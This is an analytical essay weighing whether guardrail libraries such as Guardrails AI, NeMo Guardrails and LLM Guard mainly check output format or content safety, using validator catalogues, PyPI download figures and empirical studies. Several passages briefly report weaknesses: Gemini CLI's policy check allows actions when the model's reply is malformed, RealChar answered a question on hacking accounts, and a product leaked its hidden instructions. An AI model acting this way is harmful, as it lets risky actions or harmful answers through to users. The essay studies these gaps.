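Snowglobe soon became prominent enough that its name was used for the company. The conference organiser AI Engineer titles its profile of the business *Snowglobe* and mentions Guardrails AI as the maker. The library's documentation index moved to Snowglobe's website.

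### Harvey buys the company

On September 9, 2026, Harvey (2026) announced that it had bought Guardrails AI, which it called an "AI security platform for agents". Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, credited Guardrails AI with creating the first open-source guardrails that help teams find where their agents stray from intended behaviour.

That is a generous description of a library whose first README was about structure, type and quality, and whose prototype processed a credit card agreement. It shows why a buyer's account in 2026 is weak evidence about a project's origins in 2023. Rajpal's own account has changed less, though it no longer mentions JSON. In Harvey's announcement, she says the hard part of shipping AI is knowing how it behaves on inputs nobody thought to test. She made much the same point to Latent Space three years earlier, when she described the long tail of inputs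 that no test covers.

The purchase leaves the future of the open-source library unclear. In its announcement, Harvey praised the framework and said the team would start immediately on Harvey's own AI projects, but did not commit to maintaining the library. The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* reports that Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, treats acquisitions as "acquihires", buying companies mainly for strong teams rather than particular products.

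By then, the library already depended less on its maker. In *Migrating to 0.11.0*, Guardrails AI said it would close its private registry of validators, and the servers that ran some validators' models, on August 6, 2026. The validators are now ordinary packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and developers no longer need a key from the company to install them. The existing code should therefore keep working even if Harvey doesn't maintain it.

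The change affects content checks more than format checks. A developer who used the company's servers to detect personal data now has to run the model locally or host it somewhere else, whereas checking whether text is valid JSON never needed a server. If developers respond to the extra work by dropping some validators, they will probably drop the ones that rely on machine-learning models first, and the library could move back towards its 2023 uses.

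Maintenance also matters because a compromised package is more dangerous if nobody is looking after it. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker published a malicious version of the library on PyPI on May 11, 2026. Security researchers spotted it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had leaked through their own systems. They told users to move to a clean version and told anyone who had installed the malicious one to replace their passwords and access keys.

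Something similar has already happened to LLM Guard. Palo Alto Networks bought its maker, Protect AI, and then, according to Ben at the competing vendor Grepture, development slowed until the project was archived in July 2026. Grepture has an interest in making the project sound abandoned because it wants LLM Guard's users as customers, but it is easy to check whether a repository is archived. On the evidence so far, Guardrails AI has not been archived.

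### Projects that started elsewhere

LLM Guard, Protect AI's security toolkit, is a clear counterexample to the claim that all guardrail libraries began with JSON. Ben's summary of its scanners lists personal data, secrets such as passwords, prompt injection, toxicity, bias, code and, last, output validation.

LLM Guard is also an example of how little a feature list shows about use. Ben advises its users to work out what they rely on before they migrate, and warns that it is usually less than they think. He offers no figures, and a vendor has good reason to make switching sound easy. But if he's right, many teams that installed this security toolkit, with its more than 35 scanners, were using only a few of them. Protect AI's description of the toolkit doesn't indicate which ones.

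NeMo Guardrails is a less clear case because NVIDIA's toolkit can extract structured data as well as keep a chatbot on topic, but format still isn't the main part of it. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.21.0 describe a new engine that saves time by running several rails in parallel, with content safety, topic safety and jailbreak detection as the examples. NVIDIA presumably expects people to run the checks it optimises. The release is recent, however, so it is better evidence of NVIDIA's current priorities than of its reasons for starting the project.

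NVIDIA's label for Guardrails AI, "parsing the output", was a fair summary of the March 2023 README. By September 2025, Guardrails AI was promoting its product together with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Plushcap lists a post by Guardrails AI co-founder Zayd Simjee titled *Guardrails AI and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails - A Comprehensive Approach to AI Safety*.

OpenAI offers Structured Outputs and OpenAI Guardrails as separate products, and Guardrails has its own documentation for Python and TypeScript. The two may still overlap, but a developer who wants only valid JSON from an OpenAI model can get it without installing the guardrails package. The people who wrote to Rajpal in spring 2023 didn't have that option. An installation of OpenAI Guardrails is therefore better evidence of interest in content checks than an installation of Guardrails AI was in its first year.

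## What package registries show

PyPI has records relevant to two of the four claims. Counting the validators it lists for Guardrails AI gives a fairly clear answer on the claim about what the libraries contain. Its download logs might help with the claim about how the libraries are used, but they don't give a clear answer.

### Sorting the validators

PyPI lists 76 projects from Guardrails AI, nearly all with a short description. Eleven are the core library, its supporting software and parts of Snowglobe. The other 65 are validators, the same number as on the company's own hub.

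A simple way to sort the checks is by what would be wrong with a text that failed. If a check fits two categories, it goes in the one that matches the purpose given in its description, regardless of how it works internally.

| What is wrong with a failing text | Count | Validators |
|---|---|---|
| **Format and text shape:** wrong notation, length or pattern, or a value that isn't allowed | 18 | Contains String, Cucumber Expression Match, Ends With, Has URL, Lowercase, One Line, Reading Time, Regex Match, Two Words, Uppercase, Valid Choices, Valid HTML, Valid JSON, Valid Length, Valid OpenAPI Spec, Valid Range, Valid SQL, Valid URL |
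| **Harmful content:** abusive, biased, sexual or otherwise unsafe material | 9 | Bert Toxic, Bias Check, Llama Guard 7B, NSFW Text, Profanity Free, Sensitive Topics, ShieldGemma 2B, Toxic Language, Toxic Language LLM |
| **Privacy:** personal data | 3 | Detect PII, Guardrails PII, Presidio GLiNER PII |
| **Security:** an attack, or a leak that could help an attacker | 9 | Detect Jailbreak, Detect Prompt Injection, Detect System Prompt Leakage, Exclude SQL Predicates, Internal Domains, Prompt Injection Detector, Secrets Present, Unusual Prompt, Web Sanitization |
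| **Factual support:** a mismatch with a source, a known answer or the outside world | 10 | Endpoint Is Reachable, Extracted Summary Sentences Match, Provenance Embeddings, Provenance LLM, Provenance NLI, Saliency Check, Similar To Document, Similar To Previous Values, Valid Address, Wiki Provenance |
| **Other:** mostly relevance, style or a business's preferences | 16 | Ban List, Competitor Check, Gibberish Text, LLM Critic, Logic Check, Mentions Drugs, Politeness Check, QA Relevance LLM Eval, Quotes Price, Reading Level, Redundant Sentences, Relevancy Evaluator, Response Evaluator, Responsiveness Check, Restrict To Topic, Sky Validator |

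Format is the largest single category in Guardrails AI, with 18 of the 65 validators (28%), but this is well short of a majority. Content-safety checks, which cover harmful content, privacy and security, account for 21. The claim that guardrail libraries contain mainly format validators is therefore false even for Guardrails AI, the library that best fits the sceptic's view.

Some of the placements are debatable. Valid SQL checks that a database query has correct syntax and, if the developer supplies the database's structure, that the query fits it. A query that deletes every customer record could pass, so this is a format check. Exclude SQL Predicates also inspects the form of a query, but it looks for particular terms in order to prevent SQL injection attacks, according to its description, so it is a security check under the rule. Web Sanitization is also a security check, because it scans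 for strings that could make a reader's browser run code, and such strings can appear in valid HTML.

Other cases are doubtful for different reasons. Endpoint Is Reachable and Valid Address check something that looks like format, but they rely on outside information (Valid Address queries Google Maps). Ban List depends entirely on what the developer bans. Reading Level, Redundant Sentences and Gibberish Text concern the quality of the writing, and Quotes Price requires a price to appear. Counting all nine doubtful validators as format would raise that category to 27, still less than half.

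The comparison between format and safety is less stable. Safety leads by 21 to 18, but moving only Exclude SQL Predicates and Web Sanitization to format would put format ahead by 20 to 19. The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

Guardrails AI's own labels mostly agree with this sorting. Its catalogue labels Two Words, Uppercase and Valid Choices "Formatting", Valid Address "Factuality", and Toxic Language LLM "Etiquette". It also labels Unusual Prompt "Etiquette", although that validator looks for trickery in what the user types. Guardrails AI's *Detect PII* gives that validator two types, privacy and security, and lists "Structured data" among its uses. A developer may well want to extract customer records as JSON and also check them for personal data.

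### What the catalogue leaves out

Counting packages gives each one equal weight, which is a bit arbitrary. Three of the validators detect toxic language by different methods, and Uppercase and Lowercase could have been one validator with a setting. Sky Validator looks for negative statements about a company called Sky Electric, so presumably few others need it.

The sceptic's better objection is that the most basic format checks don't need a validator. PyPI's *guardrails-ai*, the page for the core library, gives an example in which a developer defines a `Pet` class and passes it to the library without installing anything from the hub. DepScope's *guardrails-ai*, a page from a service that collects data about packages, lists Pydantic and a JSON Schema checker among the library's dependencies. Both are therefore installed automatically with the core library, while a toxicity check has to be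 installed separately.

This objection has some merit. Format checking is built into Guardrails AI in a way that safety checking isn't, and a developer could check field names and types without using any of the 65 validators. But this is a separate claim from the one about what most of the available checks do, and evaluating it requires knowing which features people use.

The catalogue also omits validators by other companies. For example, the PyPI page *Guardrails Blindfold* describes a validator, made by the company Blindfold, that replaces names and email addresses with placeholders. Developers can also write their own validators, many of which never reach a public registry.

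The claim about contents has less support in the other two libraries. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* groups the ready-made checks in NeMo Guardrails under content safety, jailbreak detection, topic control, personal data, security for AI agents, and connections to outside services. Format isn't among these headings. LLM Guard's JSON scanner is one of its 20 output scanners.

### How often people download the libraries

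PyPI doesn't show download counts on its pages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that the counts are highly inaccurate and not very useful, since a package with many downloads isn't necessarily good. But the raw logs are public, and they record the time of each download, the package and its version, and usually the program that fetched it.

Several websites add up these logs. One of them, pepy.tech, has a recent count for NVIDIA's toolkit on its page *nemoguardrails* and an undated one for Protect AI's LLM Guard. The latest figure for Guardrails AI comes from Harvey, which gave it when announcing the purchase and had an interest in reporting a large number. The Instructor project gives its own figure on its PyPI page, *Instructor*.

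| Library | Downloads | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor | more than 3 million a month | about April 2026 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 479,164 in 30 days | late 2026, after November 19 |
| LLM Guard | 266,751 in 30 days | undated, after May 2025 |
| Guardrails AI | more than 250,000 a month | September 2026 |

Instructor has grown quickly. A snapshot from about 2024 in code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* lists 671,740 downloads in a month. By early 2025 the project was advertising over 1 million, according to PyPI's *Instructor, The Most Popular Library for Simple Structured Outputs*. Downloads later rose to 3 million, after OpenAI and Google had begun to enforce schemas themselves. Native structured output evidently didn't end the demand for format libraries, but the number of people building on language models was also growing, so Instructor could have tripled its downloads while losing share among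 them.

### What follows from the totals

Instructor gets about twelve times as many downloads as Guardrails AI and three times as many as the three guardrail libraries combined. This is good evidence that many developers want help with format, but it doesn't show what Guardrails AI users want. If anything, their choice suggests that they want something more, since developers who want only JSON could use Instructor, a popular tool made for that. This evidence is weak, because many people install whatever the first tutorial they find recommends.

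NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard are stronger evidence against the claim that guardrail libraries are used mainly to validate structured output. If every download of Guardrails AI were for format validation and every download of the other two were for safety, format validation would account for 250,000 of about 996,000 downloads, or 25%. For it to reach half, about a third of the downloads of the other two would also have to be for format validation.

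Developers could install NeMo Guardrails or LLM Guard to handle structured output, because NeMo Guardrails can extract structured data and LLM Guard can check JSON. But LLM Guard would be an odd choice, because it depends on PyTorch and Transformers, two large machine-learning packages, as well as software for finding personal data. It also depends on json-repair, a small package that fixes broken JSON and that a developer could install by itself.

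Any single percentage for "guardrail libraries" depends mostly on which packages are counted. Adding Instructor, with all its downloads assigned to format, would raise format's share from 25% to 81%.

The dates in the table don't match either, which matters because NeMo Guardrails may have been growing. DepScope's figures from spring 2026 allow a fairer comparison. Guardrails AI had 54,486 weekly downloads, and DepScope's *nemoguardrails* lists 64,789 for NVIDIA's toolkit, so the two libraries were close. Guardrails AI's weekly figure is equivalent to about 234,000 downloads in 30 days, so Harvey's claim of 250,000 is believable.

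PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall* shows only 6,256 downloads in a month for LlamaFirewall, a set of scanners for security risks, so a library doesn't become popular just by being about safety. pepy.tech's *pydantic-ai-shields* shows 287,643 downloads in 30 days for an add-on to Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents. The add-on's "guardrail capabilities" include tracking costs, controlling which tools an agent may use, and checking inputs and outputs. Some of its users may only want to avoid a large bill, which has little to do with safety and isn't about format.

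### Why a download isn't a user

Many software teams have a server that rebuilds and tests their program whenever the code changes, and each rebuild may install every package again. If a team's server does this 20 times a day, it downloads Guardrails AI 600 times in 30 days, so about 420 such teams could account for all 250,000 downloads. The real number of teams could be far higher or lower. PyPI Stats' *FAQs* says that its counts include these automated builds and that there is no easy way to separate them, and pepy.tech's figures also include them.

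Other practices lower the counts. The installer pip keeps copies of packages it has fetched, so a second installation on the same computer may not appear in the logs. Large companies often run a mirror, a private copy of the registry. Thousands of employees could install a package from the mirror after a single download from PyPI.

Mirrors also inflate the download counts of packages that nobody uses, because many mirrors copy every package. *piiguardrails* seems to be an example. pepy.tech lists 1,569 downloads for it, all within 24 hours and spread over six versions with between 227 and 297 each. People who had just discovered the package would mostly download the newest version, so automated copying is a much more likely explanation. pepy.tech also lists 342 downloads in 30 days for *guardrail-ml*, an obscure older package, scattered across its old releases. A package with a few hundred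 downloads a month may therefore have no users.

This noise is far too small to explain the totals for the main libraries, and PyPI Stats reduces it further by excluding known mirrors by default. Automated builds are a larger concern. They could distort even a comparison between two libraries if one is more common in projects that rebuild often.

LLM Guard's download count also mixes recent adopters with servers rebuilding projects that chose it in 2024. In the quarter that pepy.tech covers, about 39% of its downloads were of versions older than the latest one. Pip normally installs the latest compatible version, so many of these downloads probably came from projects that had pinned an older version and kept rebuilding.

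A quarantine can also lower a package's download count, because it stops people from installing the package. PyPI quarantined Guardrails AI in May 2026, so any dip in its downloads after that would not be evidence of less interest in the library. DepScope's figure dates from about a week before the quarantine.

### Packages that install other packages

Dependencies make it especially hard to compare format tools with safety tools. When a developer installs Guardrails AI, pip also installs the JSON Schema checker `jsonschema`, unless it is already installed. pepy.tech's *jsonschema* lists 512.3 million downloads in 30 days, roughly 2,000 times as many as Guardrails AI gets. Many kinds of software need the checker, most of them unrelated to language models, so its download count doesn't measure how often developers choose to validate a model's output.

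LLM Guard also adds to json-repair's download count, so a developer who installs LLM Guard to detect prompt injection is counted as downloading a format tool, even though they may never handle JSON. Some of Instructor's downloads are indirect too, since 48 other packages already depended on it in the French snapshot.

The README's pet example and its toxicity check both start with `pip install guardrails-ai`, so download counts can't separate the two uses. Some people presumably install the library, try an example and never use it again, and they count as much as a bank that checks every reply.

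Downloads of tracing add-ons are slightly better evidence of real use. These packages record what a library does inside an application, so people have little reason to install one unless they run the library. The OpenInference project makes one for Instructor and one for Guardrails AI. DepScope's *openinference-instrumentation-instructor* shows 33,489 downloads a week in spring 2026, and Cloudsmith's *openinference-instrumentation-guardrails* shows 89 a week in about September 2025.

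A ratio of nearly 400 to one is far larger than the ratio between the libraries themselves, but it is weak evidence that few people run Guardrails AI in serious applications. The two figures come from different trackers and dates. Guardrails AI also depends on OpenTelemetry, a standard set of tools for this kind of recording, so its users may have less need for an add-on. Even if few people did run it in serious applications, that wouldn't show whether they were checking format or safety.

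### GitHub stars

Stars on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, are even weaker evidence. A star is a public bookmark that takes one click, and people can give one to a project they never install. ecosyste.ms' *567-labs/instructor* lists 12,479 stars for Instructor in March 2026. That is evidence that many programmers noticed a format tool, but not of how they or anyone else use guardrail libraries.

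People also sell fake stars, although nothing here suggests that any of these projects bought them. The Linux Foundation similarly warns on its page for NeMo Guardrails that people can artificially inflate the number of forks, which are copies of a project's code. The same page shows only 38 package downloads, while pepy.tech counts hundreds of thousands, so the page's data are presumably incomplete.

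A package can show another project's stars without any cheating. ecosyste.ms' *custom-guardrails* lists 72 downloads in a month and 4,655 stars for what seems to be a copy of NeMo Guardrails. The stars belong to NVIDIA's original, which the copy's page apparently still links to. A ranking by stars would put this nearly unused copy level with the original.

### The count that would help most

Because the validators are now separate packages, the logs could show whether more people download Valid JSON or Toxic Language. This would be much better evidence than any total for a whole library. Nobody seems to have published the comparison, but it needs only a short query, adapted here from the Python Packaging User Guide:

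```
SELECT file.project, COUNT(*) AS downloads
FROM `bigquery-public-data.pypi.file_downloads`
WHERE file.project IN (
    'guardrails-ai-valid-json',
    'guardrails-ai-toxic-language')
  AND details.installer.name IN ('pip', 'uv')
  AND DATE(timestamp) BETWEEN
    DATE_SUB(CURRENT_DATE(), INTERVAL 30 DAY)
    AND CURRENT_DATE()
GROUP BY file.project
```

The installer filter keeps only downloads by pip and uv, the two programs Guardrails AI recommends for installing validators, which removes most copying by mirrors. This makes little difference for a popular package. In the guide's example, the testing tool pytest had 26.2 million downloads in a month, and pip accounted for 93% of them. The filter could make a big difference for a validator with only a few hundred downloads.

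A full comparison would run the query for all 65 validators and total the results by category. It would still miss installations from the company's old private registry, which don't appear in PyPI's logs. It would also undercount format checks, since a developer who relies on a Pydantic class downloads no validator. If format validators still led despite the undercount, that would strongly support the sceptic's view. A lead for toxicity and privacy validators would be harder to interpret.

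The closest published figure is for a different kind of package, *guardrails-jsonformer*, which helps open models generate JSON. DepScope lists it at 151 downloads a week, barely more than an abandoned package gets. This doesn't mean that Guardrails AI's users have no interest in JSON, because the package is an optional extra for developers who run models through Hugging Face's software. Everyone else can get JSON from the core library without it.

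## What developers' code and survey answers show

The most direct way to test whether developers use guardrail libraries mainly to validate structured output would be to read the code of projects that import them. A researcher could collect public projects that use Guardrails AI, NeMo Guardrails or LLM Guard, list the checks each project switches on, and sort them into format, safety and other checks. Nobody seems to have published such a study for any of the three libraries, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on how people use them.

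Researchers have instead studied the broader set of programs that call language models, looking at which checks the programs contain, how they break, and what their developers find hard. These studies show how common each need is, but not which need leads people to install a guardrail library, and it could easily be a less common one.

Most users of a guardrail library could want it for content safety even if more applications need strictly formatted output. Suppose 400 applications need formatted output and 100 others need safety checks. If 5% of the first group and 50% of the second install the library, 20 will use it for format and 50, or about 70% of its users, for safety. I made up these percentages, but I would expect a difference of this kind because a developer who needs valid JSON can get it from the model provider, from Instructor or from a few lines of code, whereas a toxicity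 classifier is hard to write from scratch.

### Checks in 40 popular agents

The closest substitute for the missing count is a study of agents, programs that let a model choose and carry out actions. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular open-source agents, such as the coding tools Codex and Gemini CLI. They found 496 places where the code calls a model and extracted 5,017 rules that apply before the call, in the prompt, or to the reply. AI agents did the extraction, and human reviewers checked a sample of 1,474 rules.

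The programs enforce 3,917 of these rules in code. The others appear only in the prompt, so the model can ignore them. Weng and colleagues sorted nearly all of the enforced rules into 14 mechanisms, six of which deal with the model's reply:

| What the program does with the reply | Rules | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts and cleans up the usable part | 557 | 36 |
| Handles errors and retries | 479 | 38 |
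| Checks the schema and types | 284 | 32 |
| Assembles text that arrives in pieces | 228 | 27 |
| Requires approval before using the reply | 185 | 27 |
| Checks for an allowed value or range | 114 | 24 |

The checks on schemas, types and allowed values come closest to what Guardrails AI's format validators do. There are 398 of these and 185 approval rules, such as the one that makes the coding agent Cline ask the user before it runs a tool. The ratio stays at about two to one when rules that apply before the call are included. Rules about the shape and length of the input add 463 to the format side, for a total of 861, and limits on which tools and models the program may use add 207 to the safety side, for a total of 392.

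This supports the sceptic's view of what developers check, at least in agents. None of the 14 mechanisms checks for toxic language or personal data. A few of the 169 enforced rules that fit no mechanism could do so, but such checks can't be common.

Counting projects instead of rules gives a different result. Of the 40 agents, 32 check schemas or types and 27 have approval steps, so at least 19 must do both (32 + 27 − 40 = 19). That leaves at most 13 agents, about a third of the sample, that could fit the strict reading of the use claim (format checks and no safety checks). This assumes that an approval step is a safety check, which is debatable, because a person who clicks "allow" is judging an action, while a content-safety check usually evaluates text.

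Applying these numbers to guardrail libraries has two larger problems. Weng and colleagues excluded chatbots and question-answering systems that only produce text, where developers have the most reason to worry about insults. They also counted all rules together, whether the developer wrote the code or a library supplied it. One of their examples, the computer-use agent UFO, validates replies with Pydantic, but no guardrail library appears in any of the examples for the 14 mechanisms.

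Only 19 of the 40 agents in the study use native structured output, where the model is asked for a reply that follows a schema, and they do so in just 59 rules. These counts understate how much structured data the agents receive, because they can also get it when a model calls a tool. Still, many popular projects in 2026 were evidently parsing and cleaning up replies themselves, more than a year after the first large providers began to enforce schemas.

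### Form and meaning

Weng and colleagues also asked whether the checks were good enough. One AI agent described what each model call was for, leaving out how the code worked. A second agent used only that description to derive the rules each call needed. The team then compared these 2,699 expected rules with the ones in the code.

The programs fell short on 63% of the rules that Weng and colleagues expected them to satisfy. In 82% of the places where a program calls a model, the code has checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% satisfy every expected rule. Weng and colleagues conclude that programs check the form of a reply, such as whether it parses, more than its meaning, such as whether the model proposed an available action.

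Their data partly support this. They found 253 cases in which a program accepted a reply's content without checking it and 138 in which it ran an action without checking that the action was allowed. But they also found 249 cases in which a program checked the format only partly, so developers who care mainly about format don't necessarily check it well.

Form and meaning are also hard to separate. The research tool STORM can write an empty section into an article, which the study treats as a format problem. AgenticSeek, a general-purpose assistant, can keep an empty summary, which the study treats as a content problem. The same one-line check for empty text would catch both. Weng and colleagues labelled 2,943 of the original 5,017 rules "semantic" and 2,074 "syntactic", so by that measure the agents have more rules about meaning than about form. But a rule about meaning can serve only to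 make the program work, and most of these semantic rules probably have nothing to do with preventing harm.

The policy check in Gemini CLI is even harder to classify as a safety check or a format check, because it exists for safety but its weakness is how it handles malformed replies. Users can turn on a feature that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The model must choose whether the program should allow the action, deny it or ask the user. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or doesn't parse, the program allows the action. Five of the six ways the code can finish allow the action.

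### Approvals, sandboxes and secrets

Agent developers who rarely check for toxic language may still do a lot to prevent harm in other ways. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. The study searched their documentation, code, settings and tests for safeguards on what the agents could do.

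Of the 148 projects in which the agent can run commands on the user's computer, 137 (93%) have some form of approval or authorisation, and 103 (70%) have a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage a bad command can do. Of the 155 projects in which credentials could leak, 99 (64%) restrict where passwords and access keys can go or remove them from logs and outputs. The Secrets Present validator in Guardrails AI does something similar, but these projects mostly seem to build such protection into their own code.

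Developers' tests are further evidence of what they worry about. Dai and colleagues found security or safety tests in 95 of the 157 projects (61%). Browser Use, which lets a model operate a web browser, tests that the agent can't visit prohibited sites and that the program removes password fields from the copy of a page it gives the model. Only 8 projects (5%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks.

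These developers worry mainly about harm from actions, such as a deleted file or a leaked key. A guardrail library that scans text for insults would do little to prevent such harm. The projects handle much of their safety work outside guardrail libraries, so someone who looked only at their use of these libraries could wrongly conclude that they neglect safety.

The study by Dai and colleagues can't show whether safety checks are more common than format checks, because none of its six families of safeguards concerns output format. Even if a project validated every reply against a schema, that validation would not be counted. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a safeguard was present but didn't test whether it worked. Weng and colleagues tried to extract every rule around a model call, so their comparison of format and approval is fairer. Both samples include Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands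 and Goose.

### Faults in 100 applications

Recurring bugs are another sign of what developers need, because they create demand for tools that prevent them. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for faults in 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents. They read more than 3,000 issue reports, tested the applications, and sorted 546 defects into 18 patterns.

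In 26 of the applications, the model's output didn't suit the software that had to use it. The finance module of h2oGPT, for example, needed JSON, but the model sometimes used a different notation that the program couldn't decode. Even valid JSON could lack a required field or contain a timestamp in the wrong format. The reask loop in Guardrails AI is designed for this kind of problem.

A pattern called "lacking restrictions in prompt" affected 14 applications. RealChar, a program that plays fictional characters, answered a question about how to hack into somebody's social media account. It also admitted to being an AI when a user asked. Shao and colleagues count the admission as a failure because the program was supposed to stay in character, but it has little to do with harm, and some people would prefer a chatbot that is honest about what it is.

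The ratio of 26 to 14, nearly two to one and similar to the agent study's, is only a rough comparison of format with safety, because the "restrictions" pattern includes harmless lapses and privacy is listed separately. Shao and colleagues judged that 19 of the applications needed to guard against privacy violations and found the problem in 10 of them. If none of these 10 were among the 14, the two problems together would affect 24 applications, almost as many as the 26 for format.

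Issue reports also skew towards faults that people notice. Bad JSON can crash a program and produce an error message that a user can paste into a report, while the developer may never hear about a harmful reply to one user. Shao and colleagues looked for unreported defects too, but they started from the reports, so their list probably over-represents format faults to some extent.

In 83 applications, the developers had failed to check the format of the input, a far more common pattern than either of these. One program treated a scanned PDF as an empty document because it couldn't read the image. This is a format problem, but validating the model's output against a schema wouldn't fix it.

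Developers can add output checks to address both bad output formats and missing restrictions. Shao and colleagues recommend output validation, together with better prompts, for applications like RealChar. When they tested the database tool DB-GPT, they found that applying a fixed rule or retrying with the error message could repair 27% of its invalid queries. These findings are reasons to install a guardrail library for either purpose, but they don't show how many of the 100 applications had one.

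Shao and colleagues examined the versions available on May 22, 2024, shortly before Google and OpenAI began to enforce schemas, so many of the 26 applications with incompatible output could probably fix part of the problem today by changing a setting.

### Projects that don't enforce a schema

*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many developers still don't enforce structured output. The study scanned 692 open-source projects for nine "smells", which are habits that make code fragile but aren't necessarily bugs. One smell, "No Structured Output", applies when a program treats a model's reply as structured data but never makes the model follow a structure. The study's tool flagged it in 302 projects, or 44%.

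The tool reads one Python file at a time, finds calls that generate text, and looks nearby for a schema, a parser or some other check on the structure. On a hand-labelled sample, it correctly identified 26 cases of a missing check, raised 4 false alarms and missed 8 real cases. These errors partly cancel out, so 44% is probably a reasonable estimate of the share of projects with at least one call that lacks a check.

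If a team routes all its model calls through one file that validates the replies, the tool can't connect that file to the code that calls it, so it may report a missing check that exists elsewhere. Of the 86 errors examined across all the smells, 60 involved information that moved between files or variables in ways the tool couldn't trace. A team might well put a guardrail library in a central file, so anyone who adapts this tool to count validators would have to solve this problem first.

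The 44% can support either side. The sceptic can point out that these projects need structure and don't have it, so many developers have a reason to install a format tool. But results from the tool that flagged their calls indicate that they hadn't used a format tool for those calls. If format were the main attraction of guardrail libraries, these developers should already have installed one. The remaining 56% aren't necessarily enforcing schemas, because some may only display text to a person.

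The collection of smells is a small piece of evidence about demand. The smells come from academic papers and from practical sources such as documentation, blog posts and GitHub issues. "No Structured Output" has 56 practical sources, nearly twice as many as any other smell. None of the nine smells is a missing check for harmful content. The closest are a missing system message, found in 175 projects, which can make prompt injection easier, and a missing user identifier, found in 5, which makes abuse harder to trace.

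People who write about integrating language models into software therefore seem to discuss structure a lot. However, the search was for coding habits that a program can detect in a single file, and a missing schema is a good example. Whether a chatbot needs a toxicity check depends on who uses it and for what, which the code often doesn't reveal.

This sample isn't independent of the earlier one, because Chenail-Larcher and colleagues added Shao and colleagues' 100 applications to projects they had collected themselves. (The numbers in their description of the sample add up to 592 projects, not 692, so one of them is presumably a mistake.)

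### Products that people can buy or use

All the samples so far consist of open-source projects, and companies with paying customers may behave differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, most of them commercial. These include ChatGPT Agent, the web browser Perplexity Comet, and tools businesses use to build their own agents. The index covers what was public at the end of 2025.

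In this paper, "guardrails" means protection against harmful actions, not checks for valid JSON. The paper found no documented guardrails for 9 of the 30 agents. Eight consumer agents limit what their tools can do, and seven have defences against prompt injection. Nine of the 30 agents have a documented sandbox or a similar barrier.

An agent may have guardrails even if none are documented. Staufer and colleagues relied on public material and didn't test the products. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies responded with substantive comments. A company could easily run a toxicity filter without advertising it, especially if describing the filter would help people get around it. The index also doesn't show how many of the agents validate their output, because Staufer and colleagues didn't collect that information.

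Of the 13 entries for products for building business agents, 7 mention guardrails that customers can set up but no sandbox. OpenAI's AgentKit, Salesforce and Zapier all offer optional guardrail modules. Buying one of these products, like installing Guardrails AI, doesn't show whether anyone turned on the safety checks.

The index lists an outside safety tool for at least one product. HubSpot's Breeze agents use Purple Llama, a collection of safety tools from Meta, as a protective layer around the model. The index doesn't specify which part of the collection HubSpot uses or how well it works, but HubSpot is a commercial company that adopted a published tool for safety rather than to validate output format.

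*OneShield* (2025), a paper about IBM's guardrail system of that name, describes a content check in more detail. The system was deployed on InstructLab, an IBM and Red Hat project that lets the public contribute examples for training language models. Contributors submit the examples in YAML, a structured data format used for much the same purpose as JSON. A bot ran OneShield's detectors on every new submission. Contributions had to comply with a code of conduct that bans sexualised language, insults, harassment and publishing private information such as home addresses.

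The guardrail system in this case checked the content of structured files, though an observer could easily assume it was checking their structure. The example is limited evidence of what guardrail libraries are mainly used for, because the paper describes its authors' own system and they had every reason to pick a deployment that made it look good. The bot also checked text that people had submitted, not replies from a model.

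### What developers report

Surveys could in principle settle the looser reading of the use claim, which is about people's main reason for installing a library, but people use the word "guardrails" for different things. Staufer and colleagues use it for protection against harmful actions. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues use "guardrail parameters" to mean limits on the length, waiting time and cost of a model call. Guardrails AI uses the word for both toxicity and JSON checks. If a survey asked developers only whether they used guardrails, someone who had set a 20-second time limit could truthfully answer yes.

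This problem affects the best-known finding from inside a large company. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 Microsoft engineers, data scientists, managers and others who worked on products with language models. They then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees who had contributed to code repositories involving language models. They list "establishing extensive guardrails" among the practices that teams had broadly adopted.

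This shows that guardrails of some kind were common at Microsoft in 2024. The survey's answer options ranged from having tried a technique and recommending it, to wanting to try it, to having tried it and found it useless. This scale measures how popular guardrails are, not what they are used for, since someone who recommends them could mean a hate speech filter, a JSON check or both.

The survey's response rate was also low. Nahar and colleagues received 332 responses, of which 182 concerned language models. That is 1.4% of the people they emailed. They acknowledge that those who answered may differ from those who didn't. An engineer who has spent months on guardrails might be more willing to fill in a survey about quality problems than one who only added a model call.

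The reported difficulties are slightly more informative. Nahar and colleagues group them under nine headings, none of which is specifically about malformed or harmful output. Manual testing was the most common complaint, at 77%, while 58% reported unpredictable and made-up answers and 31% reported burdensome compliance procedures. These developers struggled most to decide whether an answer was good. Schema validation can't determine this, and a toxicity classifier does so only in a narrow sense.

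Some of the interview answers could apply to checks of either structure or content. One participant complained that a model is sometimes "gonna not do what you ask it to do", which might mean that it returns prose instead of JSON or ignores a rule about medical advice. An engineer gave a clearer example of a feature that, in rare cases, "blurbs out" its entire command. If the model was revealing its hidden instructions, the engineer's team had a use for a content check, such as Guardrails AI's validator for leaked instructions, because a schema with a text field would let the output through.

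Even a clear answer from Microsoft might not apply to the libraries on PyPI, because companies of this size build many of their own tools. A Microsoft developer who praises guardrails may never have installed Guardrails AI. About 43% of respondents reported problems with their systems for evaluating models, and one interviewee said that another team owned the system and hardly anyone on the interviewee's team understood it.

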